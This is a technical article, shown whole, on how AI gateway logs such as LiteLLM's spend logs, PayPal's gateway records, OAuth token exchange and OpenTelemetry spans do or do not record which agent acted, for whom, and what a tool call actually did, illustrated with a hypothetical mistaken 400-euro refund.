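The developers gave no reason for the change in the title or the release notes, and no other public explanation is known. They labelled it a fix, so they presumably thought the text should not have been there. Their concern may have been privacy, since prompts often contain personal information, or storage, since long conversations would quickly fill the database. Another change in v1.19.0 let people retrieve log rows by key, which would have made private text easier to reach, but this is only circumstantial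 evidence that privacy was the reason.

### Columns for dividing the bill

By the time of LiteLLM's *build(spend-logs): separate server for writing spend logs to db*, the schema no longer had columns for messages, the response, model parameters or usage. Numbers for input tokens, output tokens and their total had replaced usage. The title of pull request 1597 doesn't mention model parameters or usage.

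That change introduced a small separate program to write the log. The developers defined one data format for it, LiteLLM_IncrementSpend, with three lists of amounts to add to the totals of keys, users and teams, and a fourth list of new log rows. They still treated a log entry as one of several results of spending money.

The table continued to grow. The dates below are the latest by which each column existed, so some may be older.

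| Column | Present by | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| cache_key | Release v1.19.2 | The identifier of a cached answer |
| total_tokens, prompt_tokens, completion_tokens | The separate log writer | Token counts |
| api_base | The separate log writer | The address that received the request |
| team_id, end_user | The separate log writer | The team, and the application's own customer |
| request_tags | The separate log writer | Labels that the application supplies |
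| requester_ip_address | December 2024 | The network address of the caller |
| custom_llm_provider | December 2024 | The provider |
| messages, response | Release v1.59.0 | Text, if the administrator allows it |
| model_id, model_group | July 2025 | The deployment, and the model's public name |
| completionStartTime | July 2025 | When the answer began |
| session_id | July 2025 | An identifier that related requests can share |
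| status | July 2025 | Whether the request succeeded |
| proxy_server_request | July 2025 | The request as the gateway received it |

The team, end user and tags recorded for a request help to divide a bill. LiteLLM offers tags to its enterprise customers for tracking spend. In its example, the application tags a request with a job number and the task "run_page_classification". An investigator could use the same tags to work out which job a request belonged to, if the application had sent them.

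The network address is harder to explain as a way to track costs. The developers added it in LiteLLM's *SpendLogsPayload- track user ip* without stating a purpose. Some gateways, such as Microsoft's, can limit use by IP address, but an address is also an obvious thing to record for security. The session identifier could connect the request in which the agent asked for the refund to the one in which the application reported its result. By July 2025 the developers had added a database index on the identifier to speed up finding all the requests in a session.

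Replacing the detailed usage figures with three numbers made the log worse even as a billing record. LiteLLM still stored the price, but nobody could check it from those columns if the request had used cached tokens, which are priced at their own rate. By late April 2025, LiteLLM's *feat(realtime/): add token tracking + log usage object in spend logs* had restored the detailed figures, this time inside the metadata column. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* lists a field for tokens read from a cache.

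### The text comes back as an option

About a year after removing the text, LiteLLM offered it again. LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and its chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaffer, wrote in the announcement, *v1.59.0*, that they had "added" messages and responses to the table. They didn't mention that the table had held both before. The two columns now stayed empty unless an administrator turned on a setting, store_prompts_in_spend_logs.

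The developers merged the code in pull request 7842 between 20 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, according to LiteLLM's *Commit graph*. Jaffer appears to have written this pull request and the earlier ones that added and then removed the text, so "added" was probably shorthand rather than a sign that the developers had forgotten the earlier changes.

The same pull request, LiteLLM's *(UI - View SpendLogs Table)*, also gave administrators a page for reading the log. In its first version, the page was empty unless the administrator had chosen to store text, even though the table contained rows of costs either way. Whoever designed it evidently expected people to open the page to read conversations. Its menu entry was under "Extras", with caching and budgets.

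This time LiteLLM gave a reason. *v1.59.8 stable*, the notes for the next stable release, says that storing requests and responses "enables easier abuse detection". The next item in the list is a display of the country a request came from. Both concern what users do with a model, and neither is needed to calculate a bill. They still don't amount to a record of what an agent did, since someone looking for abuse mainly wants to read what people typed.

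Whether an investigator would find the refund's tool call in the log now depends on whether the administrator had turned the setting on.

### Daily totals take over the accounting

As the log grew, calculating spending from it became slow. LiteLLM's usage page had to add up individual rows, and some customers had more than a million. In *v1.65.0 stable*, whose sample query covers dates in March 2025, the developers introduced a table named DailyUserSpend that stores the sums.

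A July 2025 copy of the schema, Hugging Face's *schema.prisma*, has similar tables for teams and tags. Each row covers one combination of user (or team or tag), date, key, model and provider, and holds the spend, the token counts, and the numbers of successful and failed requests. If the support agent made 40 requests to one model on the day of the refund, they would all be in the same row, and nothing in it would identify the refund.

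LiteLLM has since added daily tables for organisations, end users and agents. According to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*, its usage pages now read the daily tables instead of scanning the request log, LiteLLM_SpendLogs. Administrators can turn off writes to that log and still get cost figures through outside monitoring tools.

In January 2024, LiteLLM wrote a row only after it had calculated the cost of a response. It now also logs many failures as rows with no spending, including requests it refuses because a key has used up its budget. An application that kept retrying with such a key could create millions of these rows, so LiteLLM provides a setting to prevent this.

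### What to make of the names

In the July 2025 schema, the table has 28 columns, twice as many as at the start. A developer comment above it reads "View spend, model, api_key per request". The comment is weak evidence of what the developers intended the log for, because it also appears above the next table, LiteLLM_ErrorLogs, which has no column for spend or for the key. Someone evidently copied it along with the layout.

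The word "spend" has spread in a similar way. The setting for storing conversations is named after spend logs. So is LiteLLM_SpendLogToolIndex, a companion table for tools, which appears in LiteLLM's *spend logs deletion*. Names are awkward to change once customers' databases and configuration files use them. A newcomer looking for evidence of an agent's actions could easily overlook a table with "spend" in its name, or assume that it records only costs.

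The word "audit" can mislead in the opposite direction. When an administrator resets every total to zero, LiteLLM keeps the rows in LiteLLM_SpendLogs "for Auditing Purposes". Auditing here probably means checking past spending. LiteLLM also has a table named LiteLLM_AuditLog, but it records changes to the gateway's own configuration, such as a new budget for a team, not what applications do.

The order of events supports part of the billing explanation, since LiteLLM had spend totals before it had a log, and its developers attached the log to the code that updated those totals. But their first draft of the log also included the conversation text, before the virtual key had its own column, and they later removed the text. A gateway that starts by tracking spending can evidently store much more than that requires. The code and release notes don't show why LiteLLM stopped storing the text for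 a year, or why it left storage off by default when the feature returned.

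## Who the record names: the paying account and the acting principal

A charge needs one account to pay it. If the gateway charges the support team five cents that the sales team owed, the finance department can move the money at the end of the month and nobody is worse off. One account can also stand for any number of people, because their costs add up to a single sum.

When an agent refunds 400 euros on the wrong order, an auditor wants to know the acting principal, meaning the agent that made the refund and the person it was working for. The record therefore needs both identities and the relation between them. A transfer at the end of the month can correct a charge to the wrong account, but not a mistake about who acted or for whom. If the record names Tomas when the agent was working for Maria, Tomas has to answer for a refund he knew nothing about.

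When one employee uses one program with her own key, the account and the actor are effectively the same, and a usage record identifies both. When several agents share a key, one account covers several actors. When one agent serves several people, the person behind the request can change from one minute to the next while the account stays the same.

Companies have good reasons to share keys. According to LiteLLM, removing a user from the gateway also deletes the keys she personally owns, while a team's key survives staff changes. A production agent that ran on an employee's key would stop working the day she left. In version 1.82.5 of LiteLLM's database schema, the comment above the teams table reads "Assign prod keys to groups, not individuals" ("prod" means production). This is sensible advice for keeping a service running, but it means the record doesn't name the individual.

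### LiteLLM's identity fields

LiteLLM's request log has seven fields that could help to identify someone, apart from an agent ID that belongs to its newer agent features.

| Field | Who supplies the value | What LiteLLM verifies | What the value proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key hash | The gateway, from the key that the client sent | That the key is valid | Somebody with a copy of this key sent the request |
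| Key owner | The gateway, from the key's stored details | Only the key | An administrator had assigned the key to this user |
| Team | The gateway, from the key's stored details | Only the key | The key belonged to this team |
| Organisation | The gateway, from the key's stored details | Only the key | The key belonged to this organisation |
| End user | Usually the client | Nothing, unless the name comes from a signed token | The client sent this name |
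| Tags | The client, or an administrator | Nothing, by default | Somebody chose this label |
| IP address | The gateway, from the network connection | Nothing further | The connection appeared to come from this address |

The key hash is the hardest field to fake, because a client can't put another key's hash in the log without having that key. But every copy of a key produces the same hash, so the hash can't be used to distinguish agents that share a key from each other or from someone who stole it.

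According to LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*, the gateway copies the owner, team and organisation from the key's stored details and leaves a field empty if the key has no value for it. A client can't change these values by altering its request. But they describe the key rather than the person using it. If Maria lends her key to a colleague, every row for the colleague's requests will contain Maria's name and, since version 1.109.0, her email address.

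These copied values matter most after somebody has deleted the key. LiteLLM lets administrators choose which details to store in each row's metadata column. Its current guide to the logs warns that if they leave out the key's user ID and team ID, LiteLLM can no longer recover a deleted key's user and team from its old rows. An administrator could easily leave them out by accident while removing the roughly 7 KB of repeated model information that the column usually includes. Removing that information is worthwhile, and one way to do it is to list only the details to keep. The guide's sample list keeps the key's alias, the token usage and the cost breakdown, so anyone who copied it would lose both IDs from new rows. The user and team may still be recorded elsewhere, because the setting doesn't affect the row's separate user and team columns. The 1.82.5 schema also has a table of deleted keys,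 with the owner, the team and the person who deleted each one.

If a client sends a value called "user" with its request, LiteLLM stores it in the column end_user. That field is easy to misread because the column called user contains the key's owner.

According to LiteLLM's *Customers / End-Users*, LiteLLM looks for the end user's name in up to eight places in a request, including a header that it always checks, even without configuration. The client writes all eight. But if people log in to the gateway with signed tokens and the administrator has told LiteLLM which part of the token contains the name, that verified name takes precedence over anything else in the request.

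LiteLLM warns administrators that a person with a key can put a different name in the request, and its customer report then shows the cost under that name instead of the key owner's. It recommends issuing each user a key with their ID attached and using that key for every call made on the user's behalf. Auditors face the same problem, because a row looks equally complete whether the name in it is right, wrong or invented.

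LiteLLM's *Setting Tag Budgets* suggests using tags for departments, projects, customers and product features. An administrator can attach tags to a key, a team or a model deployment, but a client can send its own, and these override the deployment's tags, according to LiteLLM's *Request Tags for Spend Tracking*. By default, LiteLLM also adds a tag with the name the client program reports, such as Claude Code. LiteLLM's *Reject Client-Side Metadata Tags* describes a setting, off by default, that rejects requests with tags in their metadata so that users can't influence budgets or routing.

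The gateway observes the IP address directly instead of relying on the caller to report it, so the address is useful for spotting a stolen key. It is weak evidence of who acted, however, because agents on the same server share an address, and a request that passed through another proxy may arrive with that proxy's address. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* lists IP address tracking as a paid feature, so some companies may not have the address at all.

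### Three agents, one key, two employees

Suppose the support team runs three agents on one server. One looks up orders, one issues refunds and one drafts replies to customers. All three use the team's key, which has no individual owner, and Maria and Tomas both give them work. At 14:03:12 the payment system refunds 400 euros on the wrong order, and both employees deny requesting it. The identity fields and costs in LiteLLM's log for the preceding seconds might look like this.

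| Finished | Key hash | Key owner | Team | Organisation | End user | Tags | IP address | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:04 | 7c1e... | (empty) | support | retail | (empty) | customer-service | 10.0.4.17 | $0.0522 |
| 14:03:07 | 7c1e... | (empty) | support | retail | (empty) | customer-service | 10.0.4.17 | $0.0398 |
| 14:03:10 | 7c1e... | (empty) | support | retail | (empty) | customer-service | 10.0.4.17 | $0.0459 |
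| 14:03:11 | 7c1e... | (empty) | support | retail | (empty) | customer-service | 10.0.4.17 | $0.0504 |

The finance department has everything it needs. The four requests cost $0.1883, and the support team pays. But somebody investigating the refund can't use these rows to answer any of the following questions:

- Which of the three agents issued the refund?
- Was that agent working for Maria or for Tomas?
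- Had the employee asked for the refund, and was she or he allowed to?
- Which of the four requests led to the refund, and which of the others were part of the same task?

Unless somebody has copied the key, the rows still show that the requests came from the support team's software, and the address is consistent with that. If the administrator had chosen to store the text, one row would probably contain the refund's tool call, and the instructions at the start of the prompt might show which agent made the call.

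If the company issued a separate key for each of its three agents, the log would show which agent sent each request. If it instead issued one for each of its two employees, as LiteLLM recommends for tracking users, the log would show whom each request was for, provided that the agents always chose the right key. To show both by key alone, the company would need six keys, one for each pairing of agent and employee. A company with 40 agents and 500 employees would need 20,000, and somebody would have to issue, replace and revoke them all.

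Filling in the end-user field is much easier. The refund agent could send "maria" with every request it makes for her. But then the agent is the only source for the name. If a bug leaves Maria's name in its memory when it starts a task for Tomas, its requests for him will be logged under her name, and nothing else in the row will reveal the mistake.

### Passing the employee's name through the agent

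*Secure shared AI agents with identity-aware access and spend controls*, by Kortam, a senior engineer at LiteLLM, describes LiteLLM's design for agents shared by several groups. The example is a finance agent that serves two business units, one with a budget of one cent and the other with $5. A user signs in and calls the agent through the gateway, which verifies the user and passes the user's ID to the agent in a header. The agent then calls a model with its own credential and copies the ID into the "user" value of its request. Kortam writes that the credential "identifies the agent making the model call", while the user value "identifies the customer or business unit whose budget applies".

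A row from this set-up can name both the agent and the party it serves, which is a clear improvement on the four rows above. But the set-up relies on the agent to copy the ID correctly, and this is its weakness. The gateway verifies the ID on the way to the agent but accepts whatever ID the agent sends back, and Kortam describes no check that the two match.

The gateway also logs the user's original call to the agent, so an investigator could later compare it with the agent's model requests. To connect them, the agent has to forward a trace ID, an identifier shared by all the requests in one task. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Gateway (A2A Protocol)*, the agent's developers are responsible for this forwarding, and LiteLLM doesn't automatically pass on the original caller's key or end-user ID when one agent calls another. Administrators can make the gateway reject any agent request that lacks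 a trace ID, according to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*. LiteLLM needs the ID to cap how much an agent spends in one session, so this spending control also creates a link that an auditor would want. The rule ensures that each request has a trace ID, but doesn't guarantee that the ID is correct.

Kortam's design is stricter with tools that the agent reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In the example, only members of a payroll group may see payroll details. Each user signs in to the tool, and LiteLLM stores the credential and attaches it to that user's later calls. The tool's server then determines what the user may see. The user's identity therefore controls access as well as cost, and the tool's server can log the user's name itself.

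LiteLLM's newest system for identifying an application's customers, introduced in version 1.111, still relies on the application to supply the right name. *Customer Management* tells developers to authenticate the customer in their own software and send the customer's organisation and member ID in headers. If the gateway has no record of the organisation, it normally creates one immediately, so a misspelt name could become a new customer. The new identities are for measuring and limiting spending, and the older end-user system is still needed to control which tools a customer can reach.

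### PayPal's signed tokens

PayPal built its gateway partly because, as Sasidharan and colleagues write, scattered provider keys left "no reliable link from a call to the human who authorized it". PayPal's developers now use personal tokens tied to their corporate identity. Business applications use a credential tied to the application's registration, and the usage record names the application but no individual. Platforms that act for users, such as software that runs agents, get their tokens from what PayPal calls a mint service.

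If Maria used such a platform, the process would go as follows.

1. Maria signs in to the platform through the company's single sign-on.
2. The sign-on system gives the platform a signed statement that Maria has signed in through that platform's own login process.
3. The platform sends the statement to the mint service, which checks the signature and confirms that the platform is registered and active.
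4. The mint service issues a signed token that names Maria as the subject and the platform as an attribute. The token can also include tags, for instance for the workflow.
5. The platform sends the token with its model requests, and the gateway verifies it without having to contact the mint service again.

The platform can't choose the subject, because the sign-on system supplies the name. It also can't act for Maria indefinitely by renewing its token, since each token expires no later than the sign-in statement it is based on. The gateway charges Maria's budget and puts the platform's name in the usage record.

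PayPal's engineers summarize their rule for labels as "Tags are attribution, never authority." The mint service accepts only the kinds of tag approved for a platform. A wrong tag can make a report inaccurate, but no tag gives a request access to more models or a larger allowance.

If the three support agents ran on such a platform, each row would name Maria or Tomas, as identified by the company's sign-on system. The rows would distinguish the agents only if each had its own platform registration or its name in a tag. If the agents ran as a business application instead, the rows would name the application and neither employee. That is reasonable for an agent that deals directly with customers, but the company would have to look elsewhere to find out which employee gave an agent a task.

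Even the best of these records shows only that Maria had signed in, not that she had asked for a refund. PayPal never stores the tokens, presumably so that nobody can steal and reuse them. An outsider reading the record eight months later therefore can't repeat the signature check and has to trust that the gateway did it properly.

### Delegation in OAuth

There is a general standard for recording that one party is acting for another. It is part of OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to a service, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. An agent presents Maria's token to the company's authorisation server, usually along with a token of its own, and receives a new token that can name them both. For the refund, the contents of the new token might be:

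```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "aud": "payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1791382080,
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "order-lookup-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the system it is for and the time it expires. The outer "sub" is Maria, for whom the agent acts. The "act" entry, called the actor claim, names the agent acting now. A second actor claim inside it names an earlier agent, which looked up the order and handed over the task. Under RFC 8693, the payment system should base its access decision on Maria and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only.

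RFC 8693 distinguishes this kind of delegation from impersonation, in which the agent receives a token that names only Maria, so the payment system can't tell the agent from her. Giving agents a separate LiteLLM key for each employee amounts to impersonation, because the row names Maria no matter which program used her key. PayPal's token is closer to delegation because it names the user and the platform separately, although Sasidharan and colleagues don't describe a chain of actors.

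The sample token would show which agent issued the refund and for whom, which answers the first two questions. It would only partly answer the third, because the scope shows that the agent could create refunds for Maria, but not that she wanted this one. An investigator can see both names only if some system logs them. The payment system is best placed to do this because it receives the refund request directly from the agent's software.

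### Spending per agent

LiteLLM_DailyAgentSpend is the per-agent version of LiteLLM's daily spending tables. In the 1.82.5 schema, it has a column for the agent but none for a user or end user. If the refund agent worked for Maria in the morning and for Tomas in the afternoon, using the same key and model for the same kind of request, LiteLLM would add both sets of requests to the same row.

The table therefore identifies an agent for billing, not as the actor in a particular event. LiteLLM announced the feature in LiteLLM's *[Preview] v1.80.10.rc.1* as an agent gateway "with Cost Tracking", and LiteLLM's *A2A Agent Cost Tracking* describes the benefit as seeing what each team or project spends on agent calls. LiteLLM's *Agent Usage* adds performance monitoring and resource planning, which also need only totals.

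The request log is more useful for attribution because it has columns for both the agent's ID and the end user. LiteLLM can tie a key to a single agent, which provides some evidence that the ID is correct. When agents share a key, LiteLLM relies on each agent to forward a header. An agent can keep its ID when its developers rewrite its instructions, so the ID in an old row doesn't show which version of the agent was running.

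### What chargeback does for identity

The advantage of billing identities is that somebody has a reason to keep them up to date. Many application logs identify a program by a name that a developer typed years ago, and nobody loses money if the name is out of date. With chargeback, a department billed for another department's agent will probably complain, and somebody will then correct the recorded owner.

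Several gateways are set up to encourage this. LiteLLM offers reports for charging other teams, customers and users. Its daily reports list usage without a key as "unattributed", and a sample team report includes an "Unassigned Team", so readers can see how much spending has no named owner. Redpanda attaches an agent's tags to each spending event as they stood at the time of the call, so past events keep the old department's name after a reorganisation. PayPal's access and budget rules refer to an organisation's leaders, and its gateway looks up who reports to whom in the company directory, so a team's budgets move with it.

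None of these companies has published figures on whether chargeback makes ownership records more accurate, so the argument rests on incentives, which have limits. The most expensive of the four requests around the refund cost about five cents, which nobody is likely to dispute. The support team's manager would also accept the bill without caring whether Maria or Tomas was responsible for it. Billing can even give people a reason to supply a false name, as LiteLLM acknowledges in its warning about the "user" value.

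An auditor also needs to know who owned the key on the day of the refund, rather than who owns it now. The owner's ID in the row is the best evidence of this. LiteLLM's separate audit log of configuration changes can help confirm it, but that log is off by default for companies without an enterprise licence. With both, the auditor can be fairly confident about which team to approach, though the team may not know whether the agent was working for Maria or Tomas, and the gateway's log doesn't show it.

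## What the record says was done: arguments and outcomes

An investigator may know which agent issued the refund and whom it was working for. She still has to establish which function the agent used, on which order and for how much, and whether the money left the account.

The customer had complained about order 58213, and the refund went to order 58231. It happened in five steps:

1. The agent's software sent a request to the model through the gateway. The request contained the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and the conversation so far, including the complaint.
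2. At 14:03:11 the model finished its response, which was the tool call shown below.
3. The software read the tool call and sent a refund request directly to the payment system. At 14:03:12 the payment system accepted the refund and replied with a reference number.
4. The software added that reply to the conversation and sent the whole conversation to the model in a second request, again through the gateway.
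5. At 14:03:15 the model finished a sentence confirming the refund.

```json
{
  "id": "call_81",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "58231", "amount": 400.00, "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

The gateway handled every step except the third, which was the only one that moved money.

### Two rows for one refund

By default, LiteLLM writes one row for each of the two model requests. The table uses column names from version 1.82.5 of LiteLLM's schema. Prices are the same as before, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and no tokens are cached. The first row records the request that finished at 14:03:11 in the earlier list of four.

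| Column | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| request_id | chatcmpl-a1 | chatcmpl-b2 |
| api_key | 7c1e... | 7c1e... |
| team_id | support | support |
| startTime | 14:03:08 | 14:03:13 |
| endTime | 14:03:11 | 14:03:15 |
| prompt_tokens | 12,000 | 12,180 |
| completion_tokens | 120 | 90 |
| spend | $0.0504 | $0.0505 |
| session_id | (empty) | (empty) |
| status | success | success |
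| proxy_server_request | (empty) | (empty) |
| response | (empty) | (empty) |

Most of what the investigator needs is missing:

| Fact about the refund | In the two rows |
|---|---|
| The function was issue_refund | Missing |
| The order was 58231 | Missing |
| The amount was 400 euros | Missing |
| The payment system acted at 14:03:12 | Missing, since it falls between the two rows |
| The payment system accepted the refund | Missing |
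| The two requests belong to one task | Missing, unless the software sends a session identifier |

The token counts offer a small clue to what happened between the two requests. The second request repeats the first request and the model's answer, 12,120 tokens in total, and adds 60 tokens of new text, about the length of a short reply from a tool. An investigator who had paired the right rows in a log shared by three agents could reasonably guess that the agent had used a tool, but a message refusing the refund could also be 60 tokens long.

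### Where the arguments are

The order number and the amount were in both the model's response and the second request, so a gateway that stores the text of either one has the arguments.

LiteLLM still leaves this storage off by default. According to its current logging guide, an administrator can turn it on in the configuration file, which requires a restart, or with a switch on the settings page, which takes effect immediately and overrides the file. Two refunds on the same afternoon could therefore leave very different records. When storage is on, LiteLLM masks strings that look like secret keys before saving the text.

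The administrator can also exclude one key or a whole team. The settings combine as follows.

| Whole gateway | Team | Key | Does LiteLLM store the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Any setting | Any setting | No |
| On | No setting | No setting | Yes |
| On | Off | On | No |
| On | On, or no setting | Off | No |

For a key excluded from text storage, LiteLLM still writes a row with the cost, tokens and identity, but leaves the request and response columns empty. The exclusion covers failed requests and batch jobs as well as ordinary chat, and a client can't override it by adding anything to its request. A support team is a likely candidate for exclusion, even at a company that stores everyone else's text, because it handles customers' personal details.

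These switches affect only the request log. LiteLLM can also send its records to outside logging tools, which still receive the text unless the administrator uses a separate redaction feature. An investigator who finds the response column empty should therefore check whether the company also sent its logs to a tool such as Langfuse.

Without the text, she may still be able to find the function's name. The 1.82.5 schema includes an index of tools, in which each entry holds a request identifier, a tool name and a time. LiteLLM's developers wrote in a comment that the index is for seeing how a tool is called in production. A second table lists every tool the gateway has discovered in model responses, with a count of calls and a policy that can mark the tool as trusted, untrusted or blocked. The schema alone doesn't show whether LiteLLM fills the index when text storage is off. If it does, the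 investigator could find every request in which a model asked for issue_refund, but the index has no column for arguments, so a refund of 400 euros would look the same as one of 40.

LiteLLM made tool calls easier to read in *v1.81.6*, a preview release with a redesigned log page. The page can show which tools the application offered to the model and which ones the model called. LiteLLM recommends it for debugging agents, including failed tool executions. However, a tool that the model "called" may not have run. The example in LiteLLM's guide is a single command that sends the model a question about the weather and the definition of a function named get_weather. The reader then opens the log page to see which tools the model called. The example doesn't include the weather function itself, so nothing could have run it.

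The agent's software decides what to do with a tool call. It might ask an employee to approve any refund over 100 euros, reject an order number that doesn't exist, or cap the amount at 250 euros. It might also have a bug that turns euros into cents. In all these cases the stored response would contain the same order and 400 euros, because the model finished writing it before the software acted. The stored text is good evidence of what the model asked for. To learn what the software sent to the payment system, the investigator needs a record from either one.

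### What "success" means

Both of the refund's rows have the status "success", which LiteLLM defines as "The LLM API request completed successfully". The only other value is "failure". LiteLLM has a separate status for guardrails, which are checks that the gateway can run on the content. The guardrail status has five values, including one for content that the guardrail flagged but allowed through and one for content that it blocked or changed. This status can reflect what the text contained, but it describes a check at the gateway, before or after the model answered, and not the payment.

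The same pair of rows can follow from quite different events at the payment system.

| What happened after the tool call | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system paid | success | success |
| The payment system refused, because the customer had already received a refund | success | success |
| The payment system paid, but its reply never arrived and the software reported a timeout | success | success |
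| The software crashed before it contacted the payment system | success | No row |
| The payment system paid, and the agent then stopped | success | No row |
| The payment system paid, and the gateway then refused the second request because the key had no budget left | success | failure |

In the first three cases, the two rows are identical apart from small differences in tokens, cost and time. In the last, the log shows a failure although the customer has the money. Someone who judged the outcome of the refund only by whether the status column shows "success" would be wrong in three of the six cases, and an agent that restarted after the apparent failure might issue the refund again.

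Stored text helps with the first two cases because the second request contains the payment system's reply. In the third, the text would be misleading. The log would contain the software's accurate report that it had received no answer, probably followed by the model's apology to the customer for the failed refund. The model's closing sentence is weaker evidence than the payment system's reply because it only summarises the software's output.

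If the agent stops after the refund, no later request carries the result, so the gateway never receives it, however much text it stores. An agent can stop there without crashing. It could reach its step limit, or a developer could have the program end by issuing the refund and sending the customer a standard confirmation, which needs no model. If the gateway refuses the second request, it has still received the result. LiteLLM's guide implies that LiteLLM stores the text of failed requests when storage is on, so the payment system's reply could survive in the row of a request that no model answered.

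### PayPal's outcome fields

PayPal's usage record is more detailed than LiteLLM's in several respects and includes a group of fields called "Outcome". Sasidharan and colleagues list the fields in an appendix. The right-hand column below shows how the refund's first request might be recorded on a PayPal-style gateway, with an agent platform that acts for signed-in users.

| Group | Fields | For the first request |
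|---|---|---|
| Identity of the request | Request ID, time, trace ID | Two identifiers and a time |
| Caller | User, application, allowance tier, tags for the platform, workflow and agent program | Maria, the agent platform |
| Routing | Model requested, its standard name, vendor, message formats, type of resource | The model and its vendor |
| Usage | Input, output, cache-read and cache-write tokens | 12,000 in, 120 out |
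| Cost | Cost of each component, total cost, and a workflow's spending and limit if it has one | $0.0504 |
| Outcome | Status, response flags, duration, time to first byte, upstream cluster | Completed in three seconds |

All of the outcome fields come from Envoy, the open-source proxy on which PayPal built the gateway. Response flags are short codes for problems such as a broken connection. The time to first byte is how long the answer took to begin, and the upstream cluster is the group of servers that received the request. An engineer investigating slow answers needs these fields, but they describe how the request travelled. Envoy would record the same values whether or not the payment system later made the payment.

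The record includes a trace ID, which could connect the two model requests and perhaps the agent's own records of what it did between them. This may be the most useful field in the row for the refund, but it only helps if the agent's software also logs the payment under the same ID.

### Tool names as a way to save tokens

In PayPal's gateway, the filter that translates each response also sends the control service a list of the tools the model invoked, along with the token counts. A gateway of this kind would therefore have had the name issue_refund in structured form when the refund's first response ended, without anyone having to search the text.

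PayPal uses the names to find unused tools. An application has to send every tool's definition with each request, and the definitions count as input tokens. The gateway compares the tools a user keeps declaring with those the model invokes within a 24-hour session window. PayPal recommends removing any that the model never invokes and estimates how many tokens the user would save per request.

Removing unused tools can save a worthwhile amount. If an agent declares 30 unused tools at 300 tokens each, every request carries 9,000 unnecessary tokens. At $4 per million tokens, they cost 3.6 cents per request, or $1.44 over 40 requests. If they were cached at a tenth of the price, the total would be about 14 cents.

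The recommendation to remove a tool depends on whether the model requested it during the window. A single request for issue_refund is enough to keep that tool off the removal list, and the details of the refund don't affect the recommendation. The published list of usage fields doesn't include the names of invoked tools. Adding them would probably be easy, because PayPal designed the record so that engineers can add fields without changing the infrastructure around it. Adding the arguments would be a bigger step, because they can contain customers' data.

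PayPal's case helps separate two possible reasons why a gateway's record lacks tool calls. The company's gateway can read tool names, and its engineers have so far used them for work on costs.

### When the tool call passes through the gateway

In the refund case, the agent's software contacts the payment system directly. A company can instead put the refund function behind an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, and have agents reach it through the gateway. The gateway then handles both the model's request for a refund and the software's attempt to carry it out. LiteLLM first offered MCP tools through its proxy in release v1.65.0.

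LiteLLM's logging format includes a record for these calls. If the payments team ran an MCP server named "payments", the refund's record could look like this.

| Field | Required? | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | issue_refund |
| arguments | Yes | Order 58231, 400.00 EUR |
| result | No | The server's reply, if custom logging code adds it |
| mcp_server_name | No | payments |
| namespaced_tool_name | No | payments/issue_refund |
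| mcp_server_cost_info | No | For example, $0.01 per call |

This is a large improvement on the two usage rows. The record must include the name and the arguments that the agent's software sent, after any cap or correction. If the software had reduced the refund to 250 euros, the MCP record would contain 250, while the model's response would still contain 400.

Recording the tool's result is optional, and a company has to write its own logging code to do it. Without that code, the record shows that a refund was attempted but not what the tool returned. The price is optional too, but LiteLLM has a built-in structure for it, with a default price per call and exceptions for particular tools. In its example, searching for a document costs two cents and fetching one costs one cent. At prices like these, the log could correctly record a 400-euro refund as a one-cent expense, because the price covers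 only the use of the tool.

The tool's full name also has its own database column, in both the request log and the daily spending tables. A company could therefore count how often each agent called payments/issue_refund on a given day, and investigate a sudden rise from 12 to 300. The daily count would not identify a single refund that went to the wrong order.

Other vendors also record tool calls that pass through their products. Databricks's gateway traces include a field named "databricks.outcome", set to success or failure, and for MCP calls they record the tool's name and arguments. Cloudflare logs traffic through its MCP portals, which give users one address for several MCP servers. The fields include the user's email address, the tool's name, the server's address and response time, and a Success field, which Cloudflare describes as "If the request succeeded".

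Success in these logs now refers to the tool call itself, so it is a better indication of whether the refund went through. But an MCP server can return a valid reply reporting that the payment system refused the refund. It is unclear from Cloudflare's short description whether the gateway counts that reply as a success.

PayPal's LLM gateway controls which models an application may call, and a separate companion system, the Cosmos.AI MCP Hub, controls which tools it may use. Sasidharan and colleagues list MCP tool calls and autonomous agents as work in progress for the LLM gateway's entry point, "with identity, policy and audit applied to every action".

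Some tools, such as web search and the execution of model-written code, run at the provider instead. The application sends one request and receives an answer that already incorporates the tool's output. LiteLLM has a field for the cost of these built-in tools, separate from the cost of tokens. The gateway's record of these actions depends on what the provider includes in its response.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool calls

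A company that buys its gateway, agent software and log storage from different vendors needs them to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, publishes such names. Its records consist of spans. Each span describes one timed step, such as a model request or a database query, and connected spans make up a trace.

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate kinds of span for model requests and tool runs. For a model request, only the operation type and the provider are always required. Token counts are recommended, including separate counts for tokens read from and written to a cache. The span has no standard field for price. Another recommended field, finish reasons, records why the model stopped, for example because it requested a tool.

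The span for running a tool, named execute_tool, has these main fields:

| Field | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the operation ended in an error |
| Tool's name | Recommended |
| Tool-call identifier | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | Opt-in |
| Result | Opt-in |

Opt-in means software should leave the field out unless someone asks for it. The conventions also make the text of model requests and responses opt-in, so LiteLLM's default matches the standard. The conventions define the result as what the tool returned "if execution was successful", so a refused refund might have an error type and no result.

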